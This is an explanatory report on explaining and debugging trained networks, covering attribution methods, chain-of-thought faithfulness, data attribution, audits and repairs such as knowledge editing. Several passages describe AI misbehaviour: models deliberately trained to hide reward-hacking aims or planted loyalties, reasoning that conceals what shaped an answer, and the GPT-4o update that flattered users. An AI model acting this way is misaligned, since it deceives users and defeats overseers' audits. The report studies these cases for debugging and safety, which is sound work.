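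Most networks also cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP has to fill the gap with values from other cases. Common versions do this without checking whether the resulting combination could exist. Kumar and colleagues recount that Slack and co-workers exploited this in 2020 with models that discriminated illegally on realistic data but behaved differently on the artificial combinations, so the explanations made them look fair.

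*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on a class of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular technique. For networks of reasonable complexity, and without further assumptions about the model or the data, the credits these methods assign cannot guarantee better than random guessing about whether raising an input will raise or lower the output. Raising an input with a positive credit may lower the output, and an input with zero credit may still affect it. Researchers studying clinical trials had assumed otherwise, taking Shapley values near zero to show that certain entry criteria had no effect on the survival results.

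The theorem concerns the worst case. The credits can be correct for simple models, and an attribution can still alert someone to snow. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found the methods unreliable in tests on eight standard datasets. They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model, then running it many times with the relevant input changed.

### The smallest change that alters the answer

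A counterfactual explanation follows much the same advice. It might tell a refused applicant that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's savings had been £2,000 higher. In the example above, counterfactuals also distinguish between the two networks, which Shapley values could not do. With an approval threshold of 25, the interacting network would refuse the applicant if either the job or the savings were lost, but the additive network would do so only if the savings were lost.

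Anyone who can run the network can check such a statement by changing the input and looking at the new answer, but attribution does not offer this check. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has one input, x, and scores it as 2 − (x − 1)². A person with x = 1 scores 2, and any change to x would lower the score. But because the average score is 0, x gets a credit of +2, and the person might wrongly conclude that raising x would raise the score.

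Counterfactuals have their own weaknesses. Several changes may each be enough to alter the decision, and whoever writes the explanation has to choose among them. The smallest change may also be one the applicant cannot make, such as becoming five years younger. Ustun and co-workers therefore restricted the search to things a person can alter. For a photograph, the smallest change may be a faint adjustment to thousands of pixels that nobody can see or interpret.

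For someone repairing the system, the larger problem is that a counterfactual shows only what change to the input would have changed the answer. MYCIN's trace gave the number of the rule responsible, so an expert could edit that rule. A developer who learns that another £2,000 would have changed the decision still does not know what to change in the network, or whether the decision was a mistake.

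### Saliency maps and their tests

Investigators who have the network's weights can calculate an attribution directly. For each pixel, they compute the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in the pixel's brightness would alter the score, and display the results as a heat map over the photograph. These saliency maps are often speckled, and researchers have invented many ways to clean them up. Guided Backpropagation, for example, sets negative values to zero as the calculation moves back through the network, which produces crisp, convincing outlines.

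In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depended on the network they were meant to explain. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, until the network had lost everything it had learned. A map that explained what the network had learned should have changed drastically. Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps did, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and a hybrid method, Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a network or any training.

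In another test, researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network to memorise them. If the map for a medical scan stays the same when the network is trained on random diagnoses, it cannot explain how the network connects scans with diagnoses.

These results made many people wary of judging maps by eye, but the tests were less decisive than they first appeared. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that the test photographs typically showed a single object in the centre. Even an untrained network might respond mainly to that object, in which case similar maps from trained and untrained networks would not be evidence against the method. They joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the item from one group. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these tasks,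 since its map highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for the untrained one.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found the opposite fault, that a map of pure random noise does extremely well on the weight test because two such maps have nothing in common. They also ran a different test, which covers the regions a map marks as important and measures how far the network's score falls. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients on this test, although it had done worse on the weight test.

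Researchers still use the randomisation tests, mostly as a minimum requirement. A reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes the result of at least one. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applied the weight test to its own new methods and found that the maps from one of them stayed almost identical after the last three layers were randomised. It also cited Binder's reservations about what such a result means.

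Tests that cover parts of an image can also mislead. A scan with grey holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the covered region mattered. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, lists the choices that can affect the result, including the size of the covered regions and what replaces them.

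Most of the older evidence also comes from convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring areas. Many newer systems are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information across them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen attribution methods on eight networks and found that the best methods for convolutional networks were often not the best for transformers. *HiLRP* (2026) tested fourteen methods on ten designs and found no earlier method reliable on every family of vision transformer. It also introduced its own method, so its comparison calls for some caution. But both studies concluded that a common measure of faithfulness was nearly useless for telling good methods from bad, and *HiLRP* could not distinguish the measure's results from noise.

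Someone who has to explain a decision in 2026 therefore cannot choose a saliency method by its general reputation. The best check is to plant a known fault in a similar network, as Ribeiro did with the huskies, and see whether the map shows it. This check only covers the kinds of faults someone thought to plant.

### Reading a language model's reasons

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length. A chain of thought can look like a better version of MYCIN's trace. MYCIN could not show why its tetracycline rule excluded young children, but a language model can readily generate the explanation that the drug stains growing teeth.

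But MYCIN could not apply a rule without adding it to the history tree, and a language model has no comparable constraint. The network computes each word from all the text before it, and something in the question may influence its answer without appearing in its reasoning. The remark about teeth may be medically correct but have played no part in the recommendation.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers plant hints. They take a multiple-choice question, add a remark that a professor favours option C, and collect the cases in which the model switches to C. They then count how often its reasoning mentions the professor. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such hints more often than seven ordinary models, which rarely did, but that the rate varied greatly with the type of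 hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts other researchers' finding that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor, because its reasoning leaves out key factors. An investigator relying on that reasoning could miss the cause of an answer.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) altered the reasoning itself by inserting a thought into the model's chain of thought, for instance that it should avoid mentioning Lincoln. Before the insertion, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave the answer it was later told to avoid 99.7% of the time. The rate fell to 26.4% when the inserted thought was extreme and to 43.6% when it was plausible. The written reasoning therefore had a strong effect on the answer, as one would hope of a real chain of thought.

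The models were much worse at reporting that effect:

| Model | Disclosed an extreme thought | Disclosed a plausible thought |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |

A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, disclosed the extreme thoughts 17.9% of the time. This makes the recorded reasoning better evidence than the model's own report of what influenced it. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may have different rates.

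Researchers can sometimes compare a network's stated reasoning with what happens inside it. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, reports Anthropic's work on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To follow how Claude reached its answers, the researchers trained a replacement model, a simpler network that imitates part of the original and is easier to read. On some easy questions Claude described a calculation, but the researchers found no internal trace of one. The replacement model is an approximation and does not capture attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh different parts of its input, so a calculation could in principle have taken place without showing up in it. An expert also needed several hours to trace even a prompt of a few dozen words, so the method is unlikely to serve as a routine check.

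Some of these results may hold the chain of thought to too high a standard. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that most safety analyses do not need a complete account of every step. It suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps the model with tasks requiring memory or planning. Rough notes for a long calculation leave out a lot, but they can still help someone find an error. The argument works best for hard problems. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), several studies have found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, while other work shows models continuing to "reason" long after they have settled on an answer.

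*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tried to distinguish incomplete reasoning from misleading reasoning. It sampled many chains of thought for the same question and calculated the chance that at least one in a batch would be faithful about the hint. With the professor hint and batches of sixteen, that chance approached 90% for one small model, gemma-3-4b-it, far above its rate for single samples, but stayed below 50% for two other models. With hints conveyed by black squares or metadata, larger batches made little difference. Omission therefore seems to explain some of the failures but not all. The finding is also of limited use after an accident, because the investigator has only the one chain of thought that the system recorded.

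In *Issues Concerning AI Transparency* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich suggested a more practical standard. Buyers of expert systems in the 1980s had insisted on explanation facilities but, by his account, never used them. He asked what a user could do with an explanation, such as change a feature it mentions and see what happens. *Position* (2026) proposes a similar test for language models. Researchers would change the factors in the question that were described as decisive in a chain of thought, then check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies.

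An investigator can test a single decision in the same way. If a model's reasoning attributes a refused loan to two missed payments, the investigator can delete them from the application and run it again. If the model still refuses the loan, the stated reason was at best incomplete. If it now approves the loan, the payments did matter in this case, but the same reason could be wrong for the next refusal. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes a similar limit across the research, where each test defines faithfulness through its own tasks, so a good result on one test is weak evidence about another. MYCIN's users did not have to repeat the check for every patient, because the same mechanism produced every trace.

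## Finding the cause of a trained network's error

With TEIRESIAS, an expert could get from MYCIN's wrong answer to the missing rule within one session. A trained network's mistake may come from the training examples, from the objective that training pursued, or from the ordinary software around the network, and neither a saliency map nor a counterfactual can reliably tell these apart. A sensible order of work is:

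1. Reproduce the error.
2. Rule out faults in the surrounding code.
3. Find the class of inputs that triggers it.
4. Form a hypothesis about what the network learned.
5. Test the hypothesis by changing the inputs or the network's internals.
6. Trace what the network learned to the data or the training objective.

### The network that steered by the grass

Around 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, built ALVINN, a network that learned to steer a vehicle from a few minutes of a person's driving. *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes how one version failed and how he found the cause. The network had only four hidden units, the neurons between input and output. They received a coarse camera image and fed thirty output units, each representing a steering direction.

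This version of Pomerleau's network had trained on two miles of a divided highway. It then drove on its own for about four miles. When it came to a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge, it swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to intervene. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), Pomerleau found the problem only after extensive tests of how the network responded to different images.

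He could study the failure safely on recorded images. Of 180 test images from the highway, 32 showed a guardrail on the left, which the network had not been trained on. Its average steering error more than doubled on those 32. Unfamiliar objects at the roadside, not just the one bridge, therefore caused steering errors, even though enough of the road was still visible to steer by.

Pomerleau then drew the weights between the camera image and each hidden unit as a picture. The weights were large in the upper corners, and the network largely ignored the centre and bottom of the image. In the training images, the upper left corner had always contained a dark triangle of grass. The further left the vehicle was, the larger the triangle appeared and the more the driver needed to steer right. The triangle's size predicted the steering so well that training had made the network depend on it, but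 the grass disappeared on the bridge.

His attempted repairs also tested this diagnosis. First he added random speckle to the training images, a common way to stop a network relying on accidental details. Every network trained this way steered worse, because the speckle hid the thin lane markings and left the grass as the only clear feature. He then changed whole regions of the images, usually near the upper corners, for instance by turning dark grass light. The resulting network had small weights in the corners and relied mainly on the line at the left edge of the lane. It steered about as well on the guardrail images as on the rest. On the same highway, it crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles before a change in the road's width disrupted its steering.

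Pomerleau doubted that a longer training drive with a few bridges in it would fix the problem. Training reduces the total error over all the images, so a network that used the grass in most of them could make large errors on the few bridges and still have a low total error. The fault thus came partly from the training objective, which averaged rare, disastrous errors in with all the others.

Reading the weights worked because each one corresponded to a particular place in the image, but Pomerleau considered it only a rough guide. He trained another network on a road with no left turns, and a picture of its weights showed little sign of a problem. He then showed the network roads at many positions and angles and recorded how strongly it activated the correct steering direction. The results clearly showed that the network suppressed the correct direction whenever the road required a left turn.

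Pomerleau also used the same technique, which he called sensitivity analysis, to rule out a suspected defect in a network that drove well. Two of its four hidden units nearly always worked against the correct direction, but when he measured their effect on a wrong direction, he found that they were suppressing it. The technique needs some property of the input that a person can vary smoothly, such as the angle of the road. Nobody could go through the units of a large modern network one at a time as he did.

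This took much more work than the MYCIN session. Pomerleau needed a set of test images, a way of drawing the weights and several retrained networks to establish one fact about grass. In both cases, though, the investigators were looking for something missing, a rule for MYCIN and pictures of bridges for Pomerleau's network, and they began only after the system had gone wrong.

### Faults in the surrounding software

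In August 2025 some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the software that runs the model.

| Began | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer texts | Worse answers from the model Sonnet 4, on 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour |
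| 25 August | A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, and obvious errors in code |
| Late August | New code for choosing words triggered a hidden fault in a compiler | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration |

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a good answer and then a poor one when nothing is broken, and the early complaints looked like this normal variation. Anthropic's routine tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed requests across its servers sent many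 more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with that change.

The compiler fault was hard to reproduce. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most probable word occasionally vanished, and they wrote a workaround. The following August they fixed what they thought was the root cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The shortcut failed only with certain configurations, and the failure could depend on what had run before it or whether the debugging tools were on. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the new code there as a precaution.

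People wrote all of this software, so on Matthias's account its programmers should always have been able to identify, isolate and fix the errors. They did fix them, but only after weeks in which the model's natural variation made the errors hard to see. The errors were not in the weights or the training data, where someone might have looked first.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributes another apparent decline the next spring to three changes in the company's programming tool, Claude Code. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Engineers discovered the harm from the instruction by removing lines from the model's standing instructions and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The deletion bug had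 passed several human and automated reviews, and the engineers took more than a week to find it. They later gave the faulty code to two of the company's own models. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

If the surrounding code is sound, the investigator may want to know which training examples produced the behaviour. Pomerleau could watch the two miles of road his network learned from, but a large language model learns from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), more than anyone can read.

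*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one approach, a tool called OLMoTrace that finds the longest passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in its training data. If a model repeats a false claim about a singer, the tool may find the page it memorised. But when a model translates or reasons, the matching fragments do not explain how it combined them.

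A different approach is to ask what the model would have done without a given example. The direct way to find out is to remove the example and train the model again, which is hopelessly expensive when there are billions of examples to try. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result from the finished network:

change in error on q ≈ −ε × (gradient for q) · H⁻¹ · (gradient for z)

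Here q is the case under investigation, z is a training example, and ε is a small increase in how much z counts during training. Removing z corresponds to a small negative ε. The gradient for z gives the direction in which z pushes the weights. H, the Hessian, measures how the training error curves as the weights change, and so how strongly the training set as a whole resists changes to them. The gradient for q is used to calculate how the resulting change in the weights affects the error on q.

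The influence calculation gives an approximate answer. Suppose a model has one weight and always predicts that number. Training on the values 1, 2 and 6 sets it to their average, 3. The calculation estimates that removing the 6 would lower the prediction to 2, but retraining without it gives 1.5. The estimate is off because it extrapolates from a tiny change in the example's importance to its complete removal. With a thousand examples, the error would be about 0.1% of the change in the prediction.

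For a real network, the main difficulty is H, which has a row and a column for every weight. A network with a billion weights would need a table of a billion billion numbers. A common approximation, K-FAC, ignores the interactions between layers and replaces each layer's table with two much smaller ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this cuts a trillion entries to two million. K-FAC still requires running the network over the training data to fill in the tables, and a gradient must be calculated for every example suspected of causing the error.

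Other methods don't use H. TracIn takes copies of the network saved during training and adds up, across the copies, how much a training step on one example would have reduced the error on another. Datamodels, a more direct method, takes a lot of computation because it trains many networks on random subsets of the data. It then fits a formula that predicts a network's output from which examples were in its training set.

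The mathematics of influence functions assumes that training has reached a point where no small change in the weights would reduce the error. Developers rarely train networks that far. Bae and co-workers showed in 2022 that, with the usual corrections, the formula instead estimates how the network would respond to an example while staying close to its present weights and predictions. That response may differ from what retraining would produce. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that several recent studies of language models found only a weak match between influence estimates and the real effect of removing examples or changing their importance.

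The highest-scoring examples also do not always contain what an investigator would expect. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ruis and co-workers looked for documents supporting the facts that two language models had stated, and found them among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Chang and co-workers found that BM25, a standard keyword search, retrieved such documents better than an influence method did. Other tests have favoured the influence methods, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the evidence as conflicting.

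A document that supports a fact may not be the one that taught it to the model, however, so Sindlinger and colleagues built a stricter test. They trained one small language model on a full training set and another on the same set without any sentence that had a certain property, such as containing a grammatical construction or stating a particular fact. If only the first model learned the construction or fact, they knew the removed sentences had taught it and could check whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property, and the results varied with the property, the size of the model and the method. An investigator can reasonably use such a ranking to decide where to look, and then retrain to check.

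A ranking of training examples would also have helped only a little with the swerving vehicle. Pictures with a lot of grass might have been placed near the top, but the ranking could not have included a bridge because the training set had no pictures of one. Somebody would have had to think of bridges to notice that they were missing.

### Searching for planted faults

Ribeiro and colleagues had planted a single fault, a classifier's reliance on the snow behind wolves. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues planted a wider range of faults. Attribution methods could reveal that a network relied on a photograph's background, but they did not reliably identify mislabelled training examples. People deciding whether a network was defective relied mainly on its predictions, not on the attributions.

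In 2022 Adebayo and co-workers tested explanations in the harder case where the investigator does not know what to look for. The explanations they tried were ineffective at exposing a false clue, especially one that is hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated that a sound network was using a false clue, which can lead a developer to try to repair something that works.

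Language models allow a broader search, because an investigator can question them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to secretly exploit errors in the reward model, the system that scores a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data found it, using prompts designed to make the model reveal its aim, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can try to label. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the aim. The exercise showed that people can find a hidden aim without being told what it is, but because only one team lacked the extra access, its failure is weak evidence of how much that access helped.

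In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of exercise into a repeatable test. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret political loyalty and opposition to AI regulation, in 56 language models, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then searched each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each search, and the search counted as a success if any guess was right.

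| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus altering the model's internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a second AI that wrote many unfinished texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Unfinished texts can help because a model trained to keep a secret as an assistant may still reveal it when continuing an ordinary document. The investigator gained almost nothing when it had to write the texts itself. Tools for examining the network's internals improved results on some models but did worse than the best prompting tools, and sparse autoencoders helped little.

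Some tools produced good clues when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them separately, but did not help the investigator find the behaviour. It used the tools too little, could not tell the useful clues from the rest, or failed to turn a clue into a hypothesis. The people in the 2020 experiment also made little use of the attributions they were shown. A tool that displays evidence of a fault may be much less useful in practice than its test results suggest. Haiku 4.5 was one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger investigator might do better with the same tools.

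The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the unfinished texts, it reached 86.6% on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The gains were much smaller on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. Pomerleau's network had also learned to follow grass from examples, in its case a driver's actions, and nothing in its data described the habit. Accidental faults are probably more like this case, so the highest success rates are likely to be optimistic.

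### Why the training record does not contain the answer

A developer who has kept the code, the data, the starting weights and the order of the examples can in principle repeat the training run. Researchers in most sciences lack such complete access to what they study. A meteorologist, for example, never knows the exact state of the atmosphere. Yet Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that even with complete access researchers do not understand how the weights develop. They call this learning opacity and trace it to three properties that training shares with complex natural systems.

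A trained network's error can depend on its starting conditions. Developers begin with random weights, and in experiments by Glorot and Bengio, changing the range these were drawn from altered the error on new cases by up to 12 percentage points for one type of neuron. A network tested by He and co-workers learned its task from one set of starting conditions but failed to learn it at all from another. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that calling these changes small is partly a matter of judgement. Developers still choose the starting conditions largely by trial and error.

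Training also involves feedback. Each step changes a weight like this:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient for that weight)

At each training step, the gradient determines how every weight changes, and it depends on the current values of all the weights. An investigator who traces one large weight in the finished network back through the training record will not find a single chain of causes, because each change to that weight also depended on the rest of the network.

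The last property is dependence on context, here the training data and the order in which they are presented. Bengio and co-workers trained a network to recognise shapes, starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles and then switching to more varied ones. Its final performance depended on when they switched. Koh and Liang altered a single training image, and the retrained network changed its answers on 16 of 30 test images. The alteration was too slight to see, so inspecting the data by eye would not have revealed the cause.

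Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be impossible to remove, because a network without these properties would not learn in the way that makes it useful. They suspect that attempts to reduce opacity, other than by building readable systems from the start, "might be a pipe dream". Pomerleau's investigation suggests that this is too pessimistic about finding faults. He compared the finished network's behaviour with the contents of its training images, and that was enough to explain the swerve and predict which change would prevent it. He did this without tracing the history of any weight, and without knowing why that particular run made the network rely so much more on the grass than on the lane markings.

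Learning opacity also makes it harder to confirm a suspected cause by retraining. Suppose a developer removes some suspect examples, retrains the network and finds that the fault is gone. The fault might also have disappeared if the developer had kept all the examples and retrained with different random starting weights. The developer has to train both versions several times and compare the results, which is easy for a network that trains in four minutes but may be unaffordable for one that trains for months.

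## Correcting a trained network and checking the correction

Pomerleau repaired his driving network by retraining it on altered images, which took only minutes. Developers can seldom afford to retrain a large language model from scratch, so they usually choose a repair that keeps most of the existing model.

| Repair | What it changes | Main cost | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | The text the model receives before each conversation | Very little | The model ignores them or applies them too widely |
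| Output filter | Which answers reach the user | A check on every answer | Misses rewordings and blocks harmless answers |
| Steering | The network's internal activity while it runs | Finding an adjustment that works | Removes only part of the fault, or garbles the text |
| Editing weights | Chosen weights in a few layers | Little computing time | Related facts go wrong |
| Further training | Potentially every weight | New examples and some computing time | Hides the fault or changes unrelated behaviour |
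| Retraining | Every weight, from a new start | Months, for a large model | Brings new faults |
| Withdrawing the version | Which model people use | Loses the version's improvements | Brings back the old version's faults |

Someone who changes one of MYCIN's rules can see the whole change by comparing the old wording with the new. The new rule may still break something that worked before, and such upkeep became a heavy burden in XCON. But a maintainer can look up which other rules use the altered conclusion. A change to the rule about tetracycline cannot affect the diagnosis unless a chain of rules connects the two. People who repair a trained network have no such chain to follow, so they depend much more on testing.

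### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT assistant. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

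OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that score the model's answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press. A small example shows how an extra signal can tip the balance. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 for quality and 4 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If only quality counts, the candid answer wins. If popularity counts for 30% of the total, the flattering answer wins:

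candid: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8

flattering: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9

The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did generally well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good results and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was especially weak evidence because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to cause the problem, and users tend to give good ratings to a model trained to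 please them.

By Sunday the fault was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The change quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version of the model for everyone, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

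Withdrawing the update worked well because it did not require OpenAI to know the cause, which the company was still investigating days later. Like reinstalling last week's file of rules, it restored a system whose behaviour people already knew, but it also removed the update's improvements. Withdrawing an update only helps when an earlier version lacks the fault.

The instructions written on Sunday night are the repair most like adding a rule, because anyone can read and delete them. But MYCIN's engine had to apply any rule whose conditions were met, while a language model may follow an instruction in one conversation and not in the next. Instructions can also cause regressions, as Anthropic's request for shorter answers did in Claude Code.

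A developer can also correct facts by storing the corrections outside the model and inserting the relevant ones into its input. This leaves the weights unchanged, but the system has to identify which questions need a correction. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) found that inserted facts can interfere with answers that should have stayed the same.

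An output filter also leaves the model unchanged. A filter that lists forbidden phrases is as readable as MYCIN's rules. Output filters suit faults that someone can recognise from the answer alone, such as a leaked password, whereas a filter for sycophancy would have to determine whether the user deserved the praise.

### Changing one fact in the weights

If a model gives the wrong name for a country's president, it seems wasteful to train it further on thousands of examples. Knowledge editing tries to change only the weights that produce the mistaken answer. Many editors treat a layer of the network as a memory that turns keys into values. The key is the pattern of internal activity when the model reads the subject, such as "United States", and the value is the layer's output, which helps to determine the answer. An editor first searches for a value that makes the model give the new answer.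 It then looks for a change to the weights, Δ, that produces this value with as little disturbance as possible. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write the problem as minimising

λ₁‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

W is the layer's table of weights. K₁ and V₁ are the keys and desired values for the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ are the keys and values for old facts the editor wants to preserve. The first term measures how far the layer's outputs for the new facts are from the desired values, and the second measures the damage to the old facts. The two λs set how much each term matters.

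Some damage is hard to avoid because many facts depend on the same weights. For example, a layer might have only two weights, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Facts A, B and C each give it different inputs. The editor wants to raise the output for A from 2 to 5 without changing the outputs for B and C.

| Fact and its input | Original output | After raising w₁ to 5 | After also lowering w₂ to −1.25 |
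|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0) | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| B (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 3.8 | 2 |
| C (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1.25 |

Raising w₁ corrects A but also changes the output for B, because B's input overlaps with A's. Lowering w₂ restores B but makes the output for C wrong. No pair of weights gives all three desired outputs. A real layer has millions of weights, but a vast number of facts and skills also depend on them, and an editor can include only a sample of these in K₀.

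Early studies of knowledge editing nevertheless reported success rates of about 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) doubted the tests behind these figures. They took questions that models had got wrong, such as whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and used six editing methods to put in the right answers. When they asked the questions in the ordinary way, the first model they tested, Llama-2, got only 38.5% right on average after editing.

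The older tests helped the models. To check the answer "Horacio Coppola", a tester would supply "Horacio" before asking for the next word, even if the model had begun with some other name. The tester also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hid anything false that came afterwards. An editing method called GRACE scored 98.3% on the old test and 1.2% on the realistic one, largely because the models it edited gave the right answer and then added errors. Of the six methods tested on this Llama-2 model, a form of ordinary further training did best on the realistic test, with 61.1%.

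Correcting one fact can also require changes to related facts. If an edit changes a player's team, the model's answers about the player's league may need to change, while the player's nationality should stay the same. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editing methods on GPT-J, a fairly old model with six billion weights. On average, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did change, but the edits also disturbed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. The damage was greatest where the model represented many such facts in similar ways. They then built a method that takes these neighbouring facts into account when planning an edit and rejects the edit if the plan looks too risky, which improved both results.

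Models are especially poor at reasoning from an edited fact. *SUIT* (2025) reports a test of 100 single edits about well-known subjects. After edits by a popular method called AlphaEdit, the model always gave the new answer when the question used another name for the subject. But it answered correctly for only 21% of the facts that followed logically from the edit, and it failed every question in one group that required two steps of inference.

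Rule-based programs are much better at carrying a correction through to related answers. After the expert in Davis's demonstration added Rule 383, MYCIN's engine used the other rules to work out how the new rule affected the diagnosis. A weight edit sets one answer, and whether the model's other answers change depends on the weights they share with it.

### Thousands of edits

Facts go out of date continually, so a useful editing method has to work many times on the same model. But new edits can overwrite earlier ones (forgetting), and the accumulated changes can ruin the model's general use of language (model collapse). Yang and colleagues found that success fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits made one after another. Liu and colleagues found that both AlphaEdit and an older method, MEMIT, failed after about 2,000.

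Much of this comes from how the changes add up. If each edit ignores earlier ones, the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits. Editing methods that also protect earlier edits slow this growth but do not stop it. Liu and colleagues found a way to make edits one at a time that, at least for a single layer, gives the same weights as making them all at once. They proved that the weights then stay within a fixed limit.

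Their results on a model called Qwen3-8B, using a standard set of invented facts, show both the progress and what remains wrong:

| | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the new answer to the edited question | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Gives it when the question is reworded | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Keeps its old answer to unrelated questions | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Score on a general knowledge exam | 72.5% | 70.5% |

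The model no longer collapses, which is an advance. But it gives the new answer to only about half of the reworded questions, and it changes most of the answers that should have stayed the same. The results are better on another set of questions, where the last edited model keeps 37.2% of its old answers. A developer who checked only the edited questions and the general exam would think the repair had gone well.

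*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also shows that a model can go through a long series of edits without collapsing. The paper studied editors that rescale each change using running averages from all the edits so far. These editors remained stable over 20,000 edits, but failed immediately when the rescaling was removed. Early edits even helped later ones, apparently by giving the editor better averages. The model's maker still has to check what each edit did to everything else.

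### Insecure code and unrelated answers

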